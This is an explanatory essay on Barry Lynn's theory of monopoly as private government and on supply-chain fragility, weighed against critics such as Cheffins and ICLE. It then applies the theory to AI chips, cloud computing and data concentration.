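# Barry Lynn's theory of monopoly power and its application to artificial intelligence

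## What does Barry Lynn mean by monopoly, and why does he call it a threat to democracy?

Barry C. Lynn is an American journalist who directs the Open Markets Institute, a Washington research group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He has set out his views in three books: *End of the Line* (2005), on the fragility of global manufacturing; *Cornered* (2010), on how a few companies came to dominate many American industries; and *Liberty from All Masters* (2020), on the political history of opposition to monopoly. Open Markets began as a program inside New America, a think tank to which Google had given over $21 million, according to Axios in *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). In June 2017 Lynn praised the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion, and that August New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, ended the think tank's relationship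 with him and his program. The Intercept (2017) obtained emails in which Lynn blamed pressure from Google. Slaughter denied that Google was involved. Lynn and his staff continued as an independent institute, which has since extended his argument to artificial intelligence.

### From dependence to private government

Lynn uses "monopoly" more broadly than the textbook sense of a sole seller that does harm through high prices and low output. He told the journalist Lynn Parramore that a monopolist need not control 100 percent of a market. A company has monopoly power if people cannot get around it and it can therefore dictate terms to them, as Paul W. Gleason put it in his Washington Monthly review of *Liberty from All Masters*. This is private power over people who depend on the company to reach a market, get a supply or be heard, and a company can hold it while keeping its prices low. Lynn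 cares most about people who sell things, such as crops, books or their own labor, because he thinks a monopolist can harm them more than it can harm shoppers.

Lynn's political argument starts from the view that American democracy assumes citizens are roughly equal in their independence. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2021, in testimony titled *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century*, that independent people dare to speak freely and act together, while someone who needs a master's favor to earn a living will watch what he says.

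When one company controls the only practical route to customers, sellers depend on it, but that dependence alone may do little harm. If a town has a single bridge and the owner charges everybody the same toll, he has no hold over anyone in particular. On Lynn's account, the danger comes when the law also lets the company treat each user differently. The bridge owner could then double one trader's toll or refuse to let him cross, so every trader has a reason to please him and to keep quiet about the toll. The owner has begun to govern the town's trade, choosing winners and losers without the restraints that law puts on a government. Lynn calls this private government. He told ProMarket during the 2016 presidential campaign that markets nearly always have a regulator and that the only choice is between a public one and a private one.

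He compares the result to the rule of King James I of England. In the interview *From King James to Google* (2024), Lynn told Justin Hendrix that James regarded the power to "make and unmake" his subjects as the art of governing. The king, he said, could grant a man the licenses he needed to prosper and take them back when the man crossed him, or when the king merely tired of him. Parliament responded in 1624 with the Statute of Monopolies. Lynn reads the statute as an attack on both the monopolist's arbitrary control of a trade, such as wine importing, and the king's arbitrary power to grant or cancel that control. In "The Antitrust Revolution," his cover essay for the October 2024 issue of *Harper's*, he applied James's phrase to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple, and wrote that they "have erected a private state over us." The comparison is limited because Amazon can only refuse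 to deal, whereas James also had courts and jailers. It holds where a refusal would ruin someone, which depends on whether that person can go elsewhere and has to be judged trade by trade.

Fear is important in Lynn's theory because he thinks monopolies protect themselves by silencing the people best placed to complain about them. His 2012 report for *Harper's*, *Killing the Competition*, describes many people who would not talk openly. In Cupertino, he asked Apple employees about a Justice Department complaint that Apple, Google, Intel and other companies had agreed not to poach one another's engineers, and many apologized and hurried off. The heads of two publishing houses called Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reckless and a bully, but both refused to be named.

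Publishers had seen Amazon use its power in January 2010. Macmillan insisted on setting its own e-book prices, while Amazon wanted them to be $9.99 or less, and Amazon removed the buttons for ordering Macmillan's books, including printed ones, for more than a week. Amazon then gave way on e-book prices. Lynn considers that much less important than the display of power, though it could equally suggest that a big supplier can win. Two people who did speak to him on the record, a former Lucasfilm engineer and a West Virginia chicken farmer, both said they could do so because they no longer needed the company they were discussing. That fits Lynn's theory. But Lynn is a campaigning journalist who chose these interviews, and a few interviews cannot show how common the fear of speaking out is.

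Lynn also describes a political harm that he thinks is newer than the others. When a company can quote each person a different price and show each person different news, people lose the shared facts they might use to discover a common grievance. He told the senators in 2021 that Google and Facebook were atomizing the public in this way.

### The chicken farmer

*Obama's Game of Chicken* (Washington Monthly, 2012) recounts that until the 1950s most American chicken farmers bought their chicks and feed from various suppliers and sold the grown birds in a market. In *Liberty from All Masters*, Lynn describes the system that replaced this one, in which the meat company Tyson provides the loan for the farmer's barns, sells him the chicks and feed, and sets a separate price for each farmer's grown birds. One farmer described the result to Lynn as a "kiss-ass economy."

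Lynn had seen the details some years before at a plant in Moorefield, West Virginia, owned by a different company, the Brazilian meat giant JBS. About 400 farmers supplied it. They owned their land and equipment but owed debt on both, so they could not easily stop. JBS required them to buy its chicks and feed, which varied in quality from farm to farm. It trucked the grown birds away and weighed them where the farmer could not check the scale. It then ranked the farmers who had delivered that day and paid them by rank. The industry calls this a tournament. People usually credit the idea to the economist Edward Lazear, who reasoned in 1981 that paying workers by rank would make them work harder. A farmer named Mike Weaver showed Lynn the sheet for one day's seventeen deliveries, in which the top farmer had earned 63 percent more per pound than the bottom one.

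Weaver told Lynn he would have welcomed a fair tournament, but complained that the company controlled everything that decided the ranking. In 2010 he spoke at two Department of Agriculture hearings on the meat industry. Afterward, he said, his flocks fell from near the top of the rankings to the bottom or near it, which cost him thousands of dollars a flock. "I can't prove a thing," he told Lynn. His ranking may have dropped for ordinary reasons. But a farmer who can't tell punishment from bad luck has the same reason to keep quiet in either case, so the system can silence him even if nobody at the plant retaliates.

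Other writers describe the same arrangement. Food & Power, an Open Markets publication and therefore not an independent source, reports that most contracts forbid farmers to share information about their pay. A law review article by Huo (2024) concludes that poultry growers cannot meaningfully negotiate their contracts or consent to them.

Charles (2014), reporting for NPR, doubted that an open market would treat farmers better, because competition in most farm commodities drives prices down and pushes the weakest out of business even without a company like Tyson. The consultancy FarmEcon, in *Competition in the U.S. Chicken Sector* (2010), defended large chicken companies, arguing that size lowers their costs and that shoppers benefit as long as the remaining companies compete on price. Both points can be right without answering Lynn's main objection. An open market may ruin a farmer, but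 nobody in it decides to ruin him in particular, and he can criticize it freely. Lynn would still object to the current system if it paid farmers well on average and sold cheap chicken. A farmer who mainly wants a higher income has less reason to care about the difference between that system and an open market.

### Why non-discrimination comes before breakups

If the harm comes from dependence combined with unequal treatment, the law can attack either one. Lynn calls the whole political tradition of doing so "antimonopoly"; antitrust law is only part of it. Congress first attacked unequal treatment, with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which put railroads under a non-discrimination rule. Such a rule requires a company that controls an essential service to serve everyone on the same terms. Lynn told Hendrix that this means everyone gets the same service at the same price, and big corporations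 wait in line behind small businesses that came first.

Three years later the Sherman Act gave the government a way to restructure monopolies or break them up. Its sponsor, Senator John Sherman, compared monopoly to monarchy long before Lynn did. Pluralistic's *We Should Not Endure a King* (2022) quotes his argument that people who reject a king in politics should not accept one over "the production, transportation, and sale of the necessaries of life." The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 extended the rule of 1887 to the telephone and the telegraph.

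Lynn thinks the Sherman Act rests on the older statute, and he would apply the two in the same order today. One reason is that railroads, telephone systems and search engines become more valuable as they connect more people. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that splitting Google's search engine into ten parts could destroy a lot of social value. A breakup can also leave the harmful power in place. In the *Harper's* essay, which First of the Month excerpted at length in *Barry Lynn's Anti-Monopoly Jeremiad*, Lynn warned that even if the government won all its cases against Google, the company would remain largely free to manipulate each person individually, because none of the cases was likely to make it treat everyone alike. If Google were split into ten small search companies, people could at least move between them, but each would still be a private government if it could favor or punish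 whom it pleased.

He does want breakups and limits on size elsewhere. He favors spreading ownership widely where production does not need scale, as in farming, retail and light manufacturing. In heavy industry he would settle for three or four rivals, and he cites the government's 1945 decision to make Alcoa share its aluminum monopoly with Kaiser and Reynolds. He also endorses structural separation, a legal ban on owning both an essential service and the businesses that compete on it, because a company has less reason to discriminate among those businesses if it owns none of them.

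Lynn's non-discrimination rule, that a network must treat everybody the same, leaves some hard questions open. A monopolist that charges everybody the same exorbitant price obeys it. Equal treatment is also harder to define for a search engine than for a railroad. A railroad can carry every barrel at one rate per mile, but a search engine has to put some shops above others, so someone must decide which differences are fair.

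### The dispute over consumer welfare

Since about 1980, American courts and enforcers have mostly followed the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output and quality. The legal scholar Robert Bork made the case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). According to Lynn's summary in *The Consumer Welfare Standard in Antitrust* (2017), another piece of Senate testimony, Bork held that antitrust should promote consumer welfare, mainly by promoting business efficiency. Ronald Reagan's antitrust chief, William Baxter, made the idea policy in the early 1980s, and administrations of both parties kept it.

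Lynn first objects that the standard changes whom the law protects. The older tradition, he says, protected the citizen as a producer with a right to bring goods to an open market. Bork replaced the producer with the consumer, and a very large company may serve a consumer who wants cheap goods well. The farmers at Moorefield can lose their independence without any change in the price of chicken. Chicken growers have faced a similar problem under the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, which Congress passed to protect livestock producers and later extended to poultry growers. Equitable Growth (2022) reports that four federal appeals courts require a plaintiff to prove harm to competition, and the act now does little for growers.

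Lynn also argues that the standard has failed by its own measures. He told the senators in 2021 that the economist John Kwoka and others had found steep price rises for many basic goods and services, and that José Azar and others had found monopolists holding wages down by 20 percent or more in most industries. If those estimates are right, they are strong evidence against how courts and agencies have applied the standard, but they do not show that prices and wages are the wrong things to measure. Lynn has to rely on the argument about liberty to show that.

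Defenders of the consumer welfare standard can turn that argument against Lynn. An enforcer whose task is to protect liberty, community and democracy can justify almost any decision, and a company cannot know in advance what the law allows. A test of price, output and quality limits the state's arbitrary power because it gives the court something to measure and the accused company something to rebut. Justice Potter Stewart raised a similar worry in 1966, when he complained in his dissent in a grocery merger case that the only consistency he could find in the Supreme Court's merger decisions was that "the Government always wins." The standard also covers more than price. Abbott Lipsky (2017), answering senators' questions after the hearing on *The Consumer Welfare Standard in Antitrust*, said that it allows a challenge to a merger that would undermine innovation. Large companies can also be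 cheaper to run, as FarmEcon argued about the chicken industry, and a rule that ignored this would make shoppers pay more to preserve other people's independence.

Lynn answers that simple rules restrain officials better than economic analysis does. He would return to something like the Justice Department's 1968 merger guidelines, which set plain market-share limits. A judge who reads a number off a table has less discretion than one who must choose between two economists' forecasts. Lynn ranks efficiency below the safe distribution of power, and he denies that consumers have received the savings Bork promised. His answer is good for mergers, where the limit can be a number, but weaker for non-discrimination rules, where somebody must still judge which differences are fair. A fixed limit will also block some mergers that would have made goods cheaper, which Lynn accepts and Bork's followers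 do not.

### Does the history bear him out?

Lynn's argument relies on his claim that antimonopoly law dispersed power in the mid-twentieth century, that this kept the country democratic, and that Bork and his allies then undid it in what he calls an intellectual coup. Brian Cheffins, a professor of corporate law at Cambridge, disputes much of this in *History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (2021). He directs his criticism at the New Brandeisians, reformers named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, and cites *Cornered* for their account of Bork's school.

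Cheffins denies that there was a golden age. The Supreme Court of the 1950s and 1960s was strict on mergers, but presidents enforced the law unevenly, and most leading industrial companies held dominant positions without much price competition. Lyndon Johnson's task force recommended new legislation to break up entrenched oligopolies, but he declined to release its report. Lynn's figures come from other parts of the economy. He reports that the market share of the five largest beef packers fell from more than 70 percent in the 1920s to roughly 25 percent in 1975, and that of the four largest grocery chains fell from 27 percent in 1933 to 16 percent in 1982. Lynn himself says that policy left heavy industry to a few companies, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Power dispersed in meat and groceries but not across the economy as a whole, so Lynn's figures do not fully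 support his broader statements about a nation of independent producers.

Cheffins explains the causes of the change around 1980 better than Lynn does. Anti-government sentiment rose from 32 percent of Americans in 1964 to 67 percent in 1980, and Democrats such as Jimmy Carter and Edward Kennedy were already deregulating airlines and trucking. Imports rose from 8 percent of the goods Americans used in 1969 to 21.2 percent in 1979, so a merger between two American manufacturers looked far less dangerous than before. Cheffins grants that Bork's school was influential, but he thinks these pressures caused much of the change. Some of Lynn's own evidence supports this view. The *Harper's* essay quotes Bork, who was later surprised that liberals had "abandoned this branch of the law" for reasons he could not quite explain. Foreign competition and distrust of government would help explain why they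 did.

Lynn's account of what the early laws were for is better supported. Sherman's speech is plainly about power as well as price. Paul (2021), a legal scholar, argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that the Sherman Act's legislative history undermines doctrines that judges later built on it. Magnuson (2026) finds that legislators wanted to channel cooperation in the economy rather than eliminate it, which is close to Lynn's view of how the founders treated competition. But evidence of the law's purpose doesn't establish its effect on democracy.

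Lynn's claim that antimonopoly law made the United States democratic is the hardest part of his history to establish. The decades he admires were also decades of racial segregation, and he conceded to ProMarket that the country was not a true democracy until the civil rights victories of the 1960s. Ownership in farming and retail was therefore most widely spread while many citizens were denied the vote. Lynn responds that economic independence helped people resist. He said that civil rights marchers in Alabama could sleep safely only on land that Black farmers owned, and that independent Black businesses largely paid for the fight against segregation. This is good evidence that people who own their livelihoods are freer to speak out, but much weaker evidence that antimonopoly law made the nation democratic, because those farmers and business owners were resisting a government that both enforced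 the antitrust laws and tolerated segregation.

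## Why does Lynn think monopoly makes supply chains fragile, and does this hold for AI chips?

Lynn's theory of monopoly began with factories. He started studying supply chains as a business journalist in 1994, fifteen years before he turned to online platforms, according to *A Political Economics of Security, Stability, and Peace*, his June 2024 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Unlike the danger from a meat company's power over its farmers, the danger he found in supply chains doesn't require a company to abuse its power. If a single company makes a part that a whole industry needs, and makes it all in one place, an earthquake there can stop the industry even if the company has treated every customer fairly.

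### How one failure stops many companies

*Built to Break* (2012), Lynn's article for the journal *Challenge*, explains how industries came to depend on such places. Until the 1990s, he writes, most big manufacturers made many of their own parts or bought each part from several suppliers, and most industrial countries made most of what they used. A fire might stop one company but rarely its rivals. Manufacturers then began to sell or close their parts plants and buy from outside suppliers, who could serve several brands at once. Those suppliers merged, and some became the only maker of a part. Lynn blames the mergers on the Reagan administration's relaxation of antitrust enforcement in 1981. He blames the trade agreements of the 1990s for letting companies and foreign governments gather the production of a part in one country. He compares each industry to a Hydra, with many heads on one body,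 because the many brands of car and laptop that shoppers still saw relied on the same suppliers.

Manufacturers also cut their stocks through just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them. *Unmade in America*, Lynn's June 2002 essay for *Harper's*, describes a Dell factory in Austin that assembled computers from about 4,500 parts. Dell held four days' worth of stock, while five years earlier computer makers had commonly held 60 days' worth or more. Dell's executives knew almost nothing about their dependence on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), because Dell's suppliers bought the chips.

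When a shared part runs out, one assembly line after another stops. Lynn calls this an industrial crash. It happens only when the part comes mostly from one region or factory, an event cuts that place off, and no substitute is readily available.

Lynn's best evidence is a comparison of two supply disruptions in Japan. In February 1997, a fire destroyed the machines Aisin Seiki used to make a brake valve for Toyota. Toyota closed its main factories within hours and fell about 70,000 vehicles behind, but its rivals used other suppliers and kept running. In July 2007, an earthquake wrecked the plant where Riken made a $3 piston ring. Toyota stopped production again, and so did eleven other car and truck companies, because all twelve bought from Riken. Toyota used just-in-time production in both years, so Lynn attributes the wider shutdown in 2007 to the shared supplier.

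A footnote in the same article suggests that stock matters more than he allows. Many American factories also used Riken's rings but escaped the shutdown because their shipments spent two to three weeks at sea, which gave them a reserve. Lynn himself listed just-in-time production among the causes of fragility when he presented *End of the Line* in October 2005, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch -- End of the Line* (2005). His institute's *Open Markets Primer on Economic Interdependence, Industrial Supply Chains, and Shocks* now holds that just-in-time production "is not the problem," though it can speed up a shock. A few weeks of stock will cover a short stoppage but won't help much if a plant takes a year to rebuild.

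Lynn also explains why companies tolerate the risk. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, a *Financial Times* reporter asked an American executive what a similar shock would do in Guangdong, the Chinese province where his company had one of its two main factories. The executive said production would stop, but "all our competitors would be in the same position." A company that paid for a second supplier would win sales if disaster came, but until then its investors would see only the higher costs.

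### Three disasters

In July 1993 an explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, Japan, destroyed half the world's capacity to make an epoxy resin used in chip casings. Lynn told the Wilson Center audience that the price of memory chips doubled and the price of personal computers rose by $100. But the Los Angeles Times, in *Technology & Telecommunications*, reported that Sumitomo resumed production in time to prevent a shortage, and that prices had risen because buyers expected one. The case also doesn't fit Lynn's history well, because one Japanese plant already made half the world's supply before the World Trade Organization existed, when, by his account, Japan still enforced strict competition laws.

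Lynn dates the first true industrial crash to September 1999, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake killed about 2,500 people in Taiwan. The chip factories in Hsinchu suffered little damage, but the airports lost power and chip exports stopped for about a week. Within days, computer factories in California and Texas began to close. In his 2002 essay, Lynn wrote that global electronics orders fell 7 percent that October, but in *End of the Line*, as quoted in Salon's *Our house of cards*, he wrote that global output fell 7 percent below predictions. The industry recovered, and the worldwide economic crash that some observers feared did not follow. The case still supports his argument about fragility, because a week-long transport stoppage on one island shut factories across an ocean.

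The earthquake and tsunami in northeastern Japan in March 2011 did far more damage. Lynn reports that Japan's industrial output fell by 15.3 percent, almost double the previous record, and by 13.5 percent even outside the disaster zone. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, which hit a much more industrial region, output had fallen by 3 percent. He attributes the difference to plants like the Renesas plant, where Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC had merged their production of microcontrollers for cars. The Los Angeles Times article *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011) describes another, a Shin-Etsu factory at Shirakawa with 20 percent of the world's capacity for advanced silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. However, the 2011 earthquake was also much stronger than Kobe's, and the loss of the Fukushima nuclear plant left factories elsewhere short of electricity,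 so missing parts did not cause all of the 13.5 percent fall.

### The forecasts of 2005

*End of the Line* predicted worse than this. Salon's reviewer took it to mean that an economic crash "of dire proportions" was imminent. Nine years later, in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (2014), Lynn and the MIT engineer Yossi Sheffi acknowledged that the global economy had not yet had a systemic supply chain disruption.

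One of Lynn's narrower warnings proved accurate. In 2005 he named a flu pandemic among the events that could devastate global production, and the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm cited his work when warning that the United States relied on just-in-time imports of respiratory masks. American hospitals ran short of masks in the 2020 pandemic, although a coronavirus caused it rather than flu.

The chip shortage that followed is harder to judge as a test of Lynn's theory. Ford lost about half its planned production in the second quarter of 2021, and Toyota's output in the third quarter was nearly 40 percent lower than a year before. In Senate testimony that December, *Promoting Competition, Growth, and Privacy Protection in the Technology Sector*, Lynn blamed TSMC for investing too little to meet demand. The economist Paul Krugman blamed a temporary surge in demand, as people stuck at home bought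 goods instead of services, and expected the shortage to ease soon. It lasted longer than he expected. Garphil Julien, a reporter at Open Markets, wrote in *Two Cheers for the New CHIPS and Science Act* (2022) that it had obstructed production for two years. But Lynn's charge against TSMC is weak. The company's capital spending had run at 30 to 50 percent of revenue since 2009 and passed 50 percent in 2021, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group skeptical of antitrust intervention. The shortage also did not start with the failure of one plant, so it was not an industrial crash in Lynn's sense. His prediction that concentrated industries would suffer repeated shortages has held up much better than his prediction of a general collapse.

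### What a second supplier is worth

In 2005, Lynn proposed dividing production up again. According to The American Prospect, *End of the Line* proposed that no company control more than a quarter of any American market, and that every company buy each component from two or three suppliers in at least two countries. Companies would also have to disclose their outsourcing relationships. At the Wilson Center, he added that no more than 25 percent of a key product should come from any one country, so the United States would need at least four source countries for any key product it didn't make.

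A calculation that is not Lynn's illustrates why he considers second suppliers so important. Suppose a product needs 50 essential parts, each from a single supplier with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and suppliers fail independently. The chance that all 50 keep working is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60.5 percent, so the chance of at least one stoppage is about 39.5 percent. If each part instead had two such suppliers, each able to meet all the demand, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.01 percent for any given part. The chance of at least one stoppage would then fall to about 0.5 percent.

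The gain depends on the suppliers failing independently. Suppose the two suppliers of each part are in the same earthquake zone, and half of each one's 1 percent risk comes from an earthquake that would stop them both. If every pair is in a different zone, the chance of at least one stoppage is about 22 percent, so adding the second suppliers removes less than half the risk. If all 100 suppliers are in a single zone, the chance drops to about 0.6 percent, but the most likely cause of a stoppage is then an earthquake that cuts off all 50 parts at once. A company in that position could go decades without a stoppage and not learn how exposed it was.

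The same arithmetic shows how the industry's risk changed between the fire of 1997 and the earthquake of 2007. If four carmakers each depend on their own 50 sole suppliers, the chance that all four stop in the same year is about 2.4 percent. If they share the same 50, it rises to 39.5 percent, even though each carmaker is no more likely to stop than before.

Keeping a second supplier costs money, because each supplier must be able to make more than it normally sells. Paul Magnusson, the *BusinessWeek* correspondent who commented on Lynn's talk in 2005, predicted stiff opposition from business, and other attendees asked whether insurance could cover the risk instead. Insurance would compensate a company for lost sales but could not supply a hospital or power station with the missing parts.

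### Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC makes them

AI companies depend on two dominant firms, Nvidia and TSMC. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models but owns no chip factories, and TSMC makes the processors. ThePrint reported in 2024 that Nvidia had roughly 80 percent of the AI chip market, or nearly all of it excluding the processors that Google, Microsoft and Amazon design for their own data centers. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, according to HSToday's *Semiconductors*, and its plants cluster around Hsinchu and Tainan in Taiwan.

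Lynn's argument about fragility applies mainly to TSMC. If Nvidia's offices burned down, TSMC could keep making the existing designs because they are files that engineers can copy, but replacing a chip factory would take more than a year. TSMC's two clusters protect it against a local fire, but a blockade of Taiwan would cut off both. Will Hunt and Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University, who have no connection to Open Markets, similarly argue in *Consolidation in the Semiconductor Supply Chain Poses Risks of Future Disruptions* that production of the most advanced logic chips has become concentrated in regions with a higher risk of natural disaster and political conflict.

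Nvidia's position is closer to the private government that Lynn sees in railroads and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia Is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* reports that regulators were concerned that the company penalized buyers who also used other chips. It also reports that Nvidia acknowledged giving scarce chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. This lets Nvidia decide which AI companies grow, though it may be a sensible way to ration chips. Nvidia says it obeys all laws and makes its products available in every cloud.

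The main alternative outside this system is the Chinese technology company Huawei, which designs AI chips called Ascend. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has adapted models to run on them. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that China could make fairly advanced chips, at a higher cost, using machines older than the newest ones from the Dutch company ASML. But those machines could not produce chips as advanced as the ones TSMC was then developing. If TSMC stopped, Huawei could keep some Chinese AI services running, but it could not replace TSMC for the rest of the world.

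### Would antimonopoly law build a second factory?

Lynn himself has written mostly about TSMC, and the work on Nvidia comes largely from his colleagues. In *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*, the institute and eight other groups asked for a full investigation of Nvidia's purchase of the software company, arguing that it would strengthen a bottleneck and weaken the whole AI stack, from chips to finished products. The institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) asked the US government to block harmful mergers and partnerships in AI and to make companies sell business lines that create serious conflicts of interest.

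These measures could weaken Nvidia's hold over its customers, but they would not make the supply of chips any safer. If a court split Nvidia into three companies, all three would probably send their designs to TSMC, as Nvidia's rival AMD already does. This is the structure Lynn compares to a Hydra, in which several companies depend on the same supplier.

Open Markets has proposed other rules that do address the factories. In 2021, *Open Markets Files Comment Letter with Department of Commerce* asked the government to make importers of computing hardware spread their orders so that contract manufacturers would have "to distribute their manufacturing capacity more widely." Importers and manufacturers would have to map their suppliers and run stress tests, and antitrust officials would have to consider where factories are as well as who owns them. In his 2024 testimony, Lynn asked for plain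 limits "designed to all but automatically prevent dangerous concentrations of industrial and computing capacity," along with public investment to deal with the most urgent threats first. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already offered $52 billion for American chip production. Julien welcomed the act but complained that it did nothing to stop companies from relying on single sources.

The ICLE paper gives the best case against Lynn's diagnosis. An advanced chip factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, and one of the newest ASML machines inside it costs over $400 million. A manufacturer that pools orders from many designers can keep such equipment busy, while a designer with its own factory often cannot. On this view, TSMC became dominant because it was good at an expensive and difficult job, and looser antitrust enforcement had little to do with it. Lynn says the Taiwanese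 government captured the industry through "brute application of capital." State money helped TSMC start, but Intel and Samsung have also spent enormous sums and still fallen behind, so capital cannot be the whole explanation. Limiting each company to a quarter of the market would require at least four leading-edge manufacturers, and it is doubtful that four could do the work.

But ICLE's argument explains why there are few manufacturers much better than it explains why their factories are so close together. A single company can build in several countries, and TSMC has committed $65 billion to three plants in Arizona. Lynn's limit on any one country's share therefore looks more achievable for chips than his limit on any one company's. The government would have to introduce the country limit slowly, because telling American buyers tomorrow to get no more than 25 percent of their advanced chips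 from Taiwan would cause the shortage that Lynn wants to prevent.

Cost is a weaker objection for AI chips than for most goods. Making chips in the United States often costs over 25 percent more than in Taiwan, according to a summary of press reports on SemiWiki. In 2024 Nvidia kept 70 to 80 percent of its revenue after paying for production. If it kept 75 percent, a 25 percent rise in all its production costs would equal about 6 percent of its revenue. Skilled workers are harder to find than money. When the GAO asked 17 experts how to reduce the risk for *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022), worker training was the only area where they all agreed action was needed. New factories are also only part of the answer, because finished chips still have to go to packaging plants, which Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* describes as another bottleneck.

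Spreading production could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. Some analysts think that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters China from attacking, since China would suffer too. Lynn rejected this reasoning in *Built to Break*. He argued that deterrence can't prevent an earthquake, and that a government may be tempted to exploit a rival's dependence, as China did in 2010 when it cut off exports of rare earth metals to Japan. AI may strengthen that temptation. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it military dominance, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. China would lose less by destroying TSMC as Huawei becomes able to make more chips.

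## How did Open Markets extend the argument to cloud computing, data and AI agents?

In the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest*, published in November 2023, Lynn and two colleagues, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya, applied his theory to the layers of the AI stack above chips. They wanted to join the debates about generative AI and internet monopoly, which had mostly been separate.

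Open Markets argued that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a few others already controlled what a new AI company needs. *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business* (Price, 2023) explains that Open Markets thought control of "upstream" infrastructure let these companies suppress possible rivals and bend the "downstream" market to their own interests. For example, a startup that wants to train a large model has to rent computing power, probably from a company that sells competing AI, and it may need that company's investment to pay for it.

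Open Markets proposed to forbid gatekeepers from discriminating in essential services, to take cloud computing away from the largest platforms, to put the platforms' data under public-interest rules and to undo their AI partnerships. It also blamed concentrated control for many harms, including propaganda, online addiction and the surveillance of workers. Monopoly explains some of these harms much better than others. It explains why a seller must accept whatever fee Amazon charges, but a small company can sell software for watching employees, and breaking up Google would not stop it.

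Lynn's colleagues have done most of the detailed work since then. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, von Thun and Daniel Hanley (2024) argued that AI partnerships work much like mergers. By then Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested $6 billion in Anthropic. An investor typically provided money and computing power in exchange for special access to the startup's technology, a lucrative customer and a stake in its success. Von Thun and Hanley expected such partners to compete less aggressively with each other, because OpenAI could not risk losing Microsoft's support and Microsoft would not want to undercut its own investment. They asked governments to nullify exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition.

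### Cloud computing

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which most AI companies rent from cloud providers. In a March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, the Open Markets Institute wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held two-thirds of the world cloud market, a figure from August 2024. That is an average of about 22 percent each, so a customer refused by one company can try the other two.

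This choice protects customers only if they can switch clouds easily. Von Thun and Hanley argue that a provider can use technical barriers to hinder customers from moving a model or its data to another cloud, and regulators have already examined providers over such restrictions. A provider can also favor the AI companies it has invested in. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, the big clouds have given AI labs massive amounts of computing power free or at steep discounts, on mostly secret terms. A lab without such a deal may pay more than its rival for the same computing power.

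The institute's best evidence that cloud companies have arbitrary power over their customers concerns speech rather than AI. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 under pressure from Senator Joseph Lieberman, and it suspended the right-wing social network Parler after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Under Lynn's theory, the problem is that Amazon was free to decide either way, even though many people would defend the second decision and some would defend both. The WikiLeaks case also suggests that a politician can use a private company's discretion to get a result that might otherwise require a court order.

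Von Thun and Hanley suggest structural separation, which would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. But there would still be three large clouds, and each could make a special deal with one lab. Open Markets therefore also wants the law to treat the cloud as a public utility, with fair and non-discriminatory prices. It wants the government to build computing capacity for startups and universities too, so that they have an alternative to the large clouds.

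Strictly equal pricing would hurt many of the small companies that Open Markets wants to help, because it would ban the credits that cloud providers give startups, which Tech Policy Press counts as discriminatory pricing. A regulator could avoid much of this harm by allowing credits that any startup can get on published terms. Political interference is harder to prevent, because a utility regulator answers to politicians. Lynn warned Hendrix before the 2024 election that Donald Trump might try to make Google and Facebook work for him. A duty to serve everyone protects dissidents only if courts will enforce it against the government's wishes.

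The European Union has started with rules on conduct. TechRadar's *Is Big Tech's grip on global influence already unbreakable?* reports that in August 2026 the European Commission moved to classify Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms.

Open Markets has also applied Lynn's argument about fragility to the cloud. Its paper *Engineering the Cloud Commons* cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a sign of how vulnerable centralized computing is. But the outage began with a faulty update to security software on Windows machines, not with a failure at a cloud company, so making companies sell their cloud businesses would not have prevented it. It resembles the Riken earthquake, because airlines and hospitals stopped at the same time when a supplier they shared failed.

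### Data

Von Thun and Hanley worry that data will help the leading AI companies stay ahead. A company with a popular AI service uses people's responses to improve its model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Von Thun and Hanley think this loop will make it exceptionally difficult for new companies to catch up, especially with platforms that also hold private data from search engines and social media.

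Economists who tested similar claims about older products found a smaller advantage than this suggests. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines kept records of people's searches for a shorter time. Patrick Bajari and colleagues, in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), found that a longer sales history improved Amazon's sales forecast for a product, though by less and less, while data on more products mostly did not help. Bajari worked for Amazon, and neither paper covers language models. Keeping old records is also different from having more users. The advantage is therefore unproven for AI, but nobody has ruled it out.

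OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a search engine or a social network, which weakens the claim about private data. If the feedback loop is strong, it now also helps OpenAI, which can learn from ChatGPT's users.

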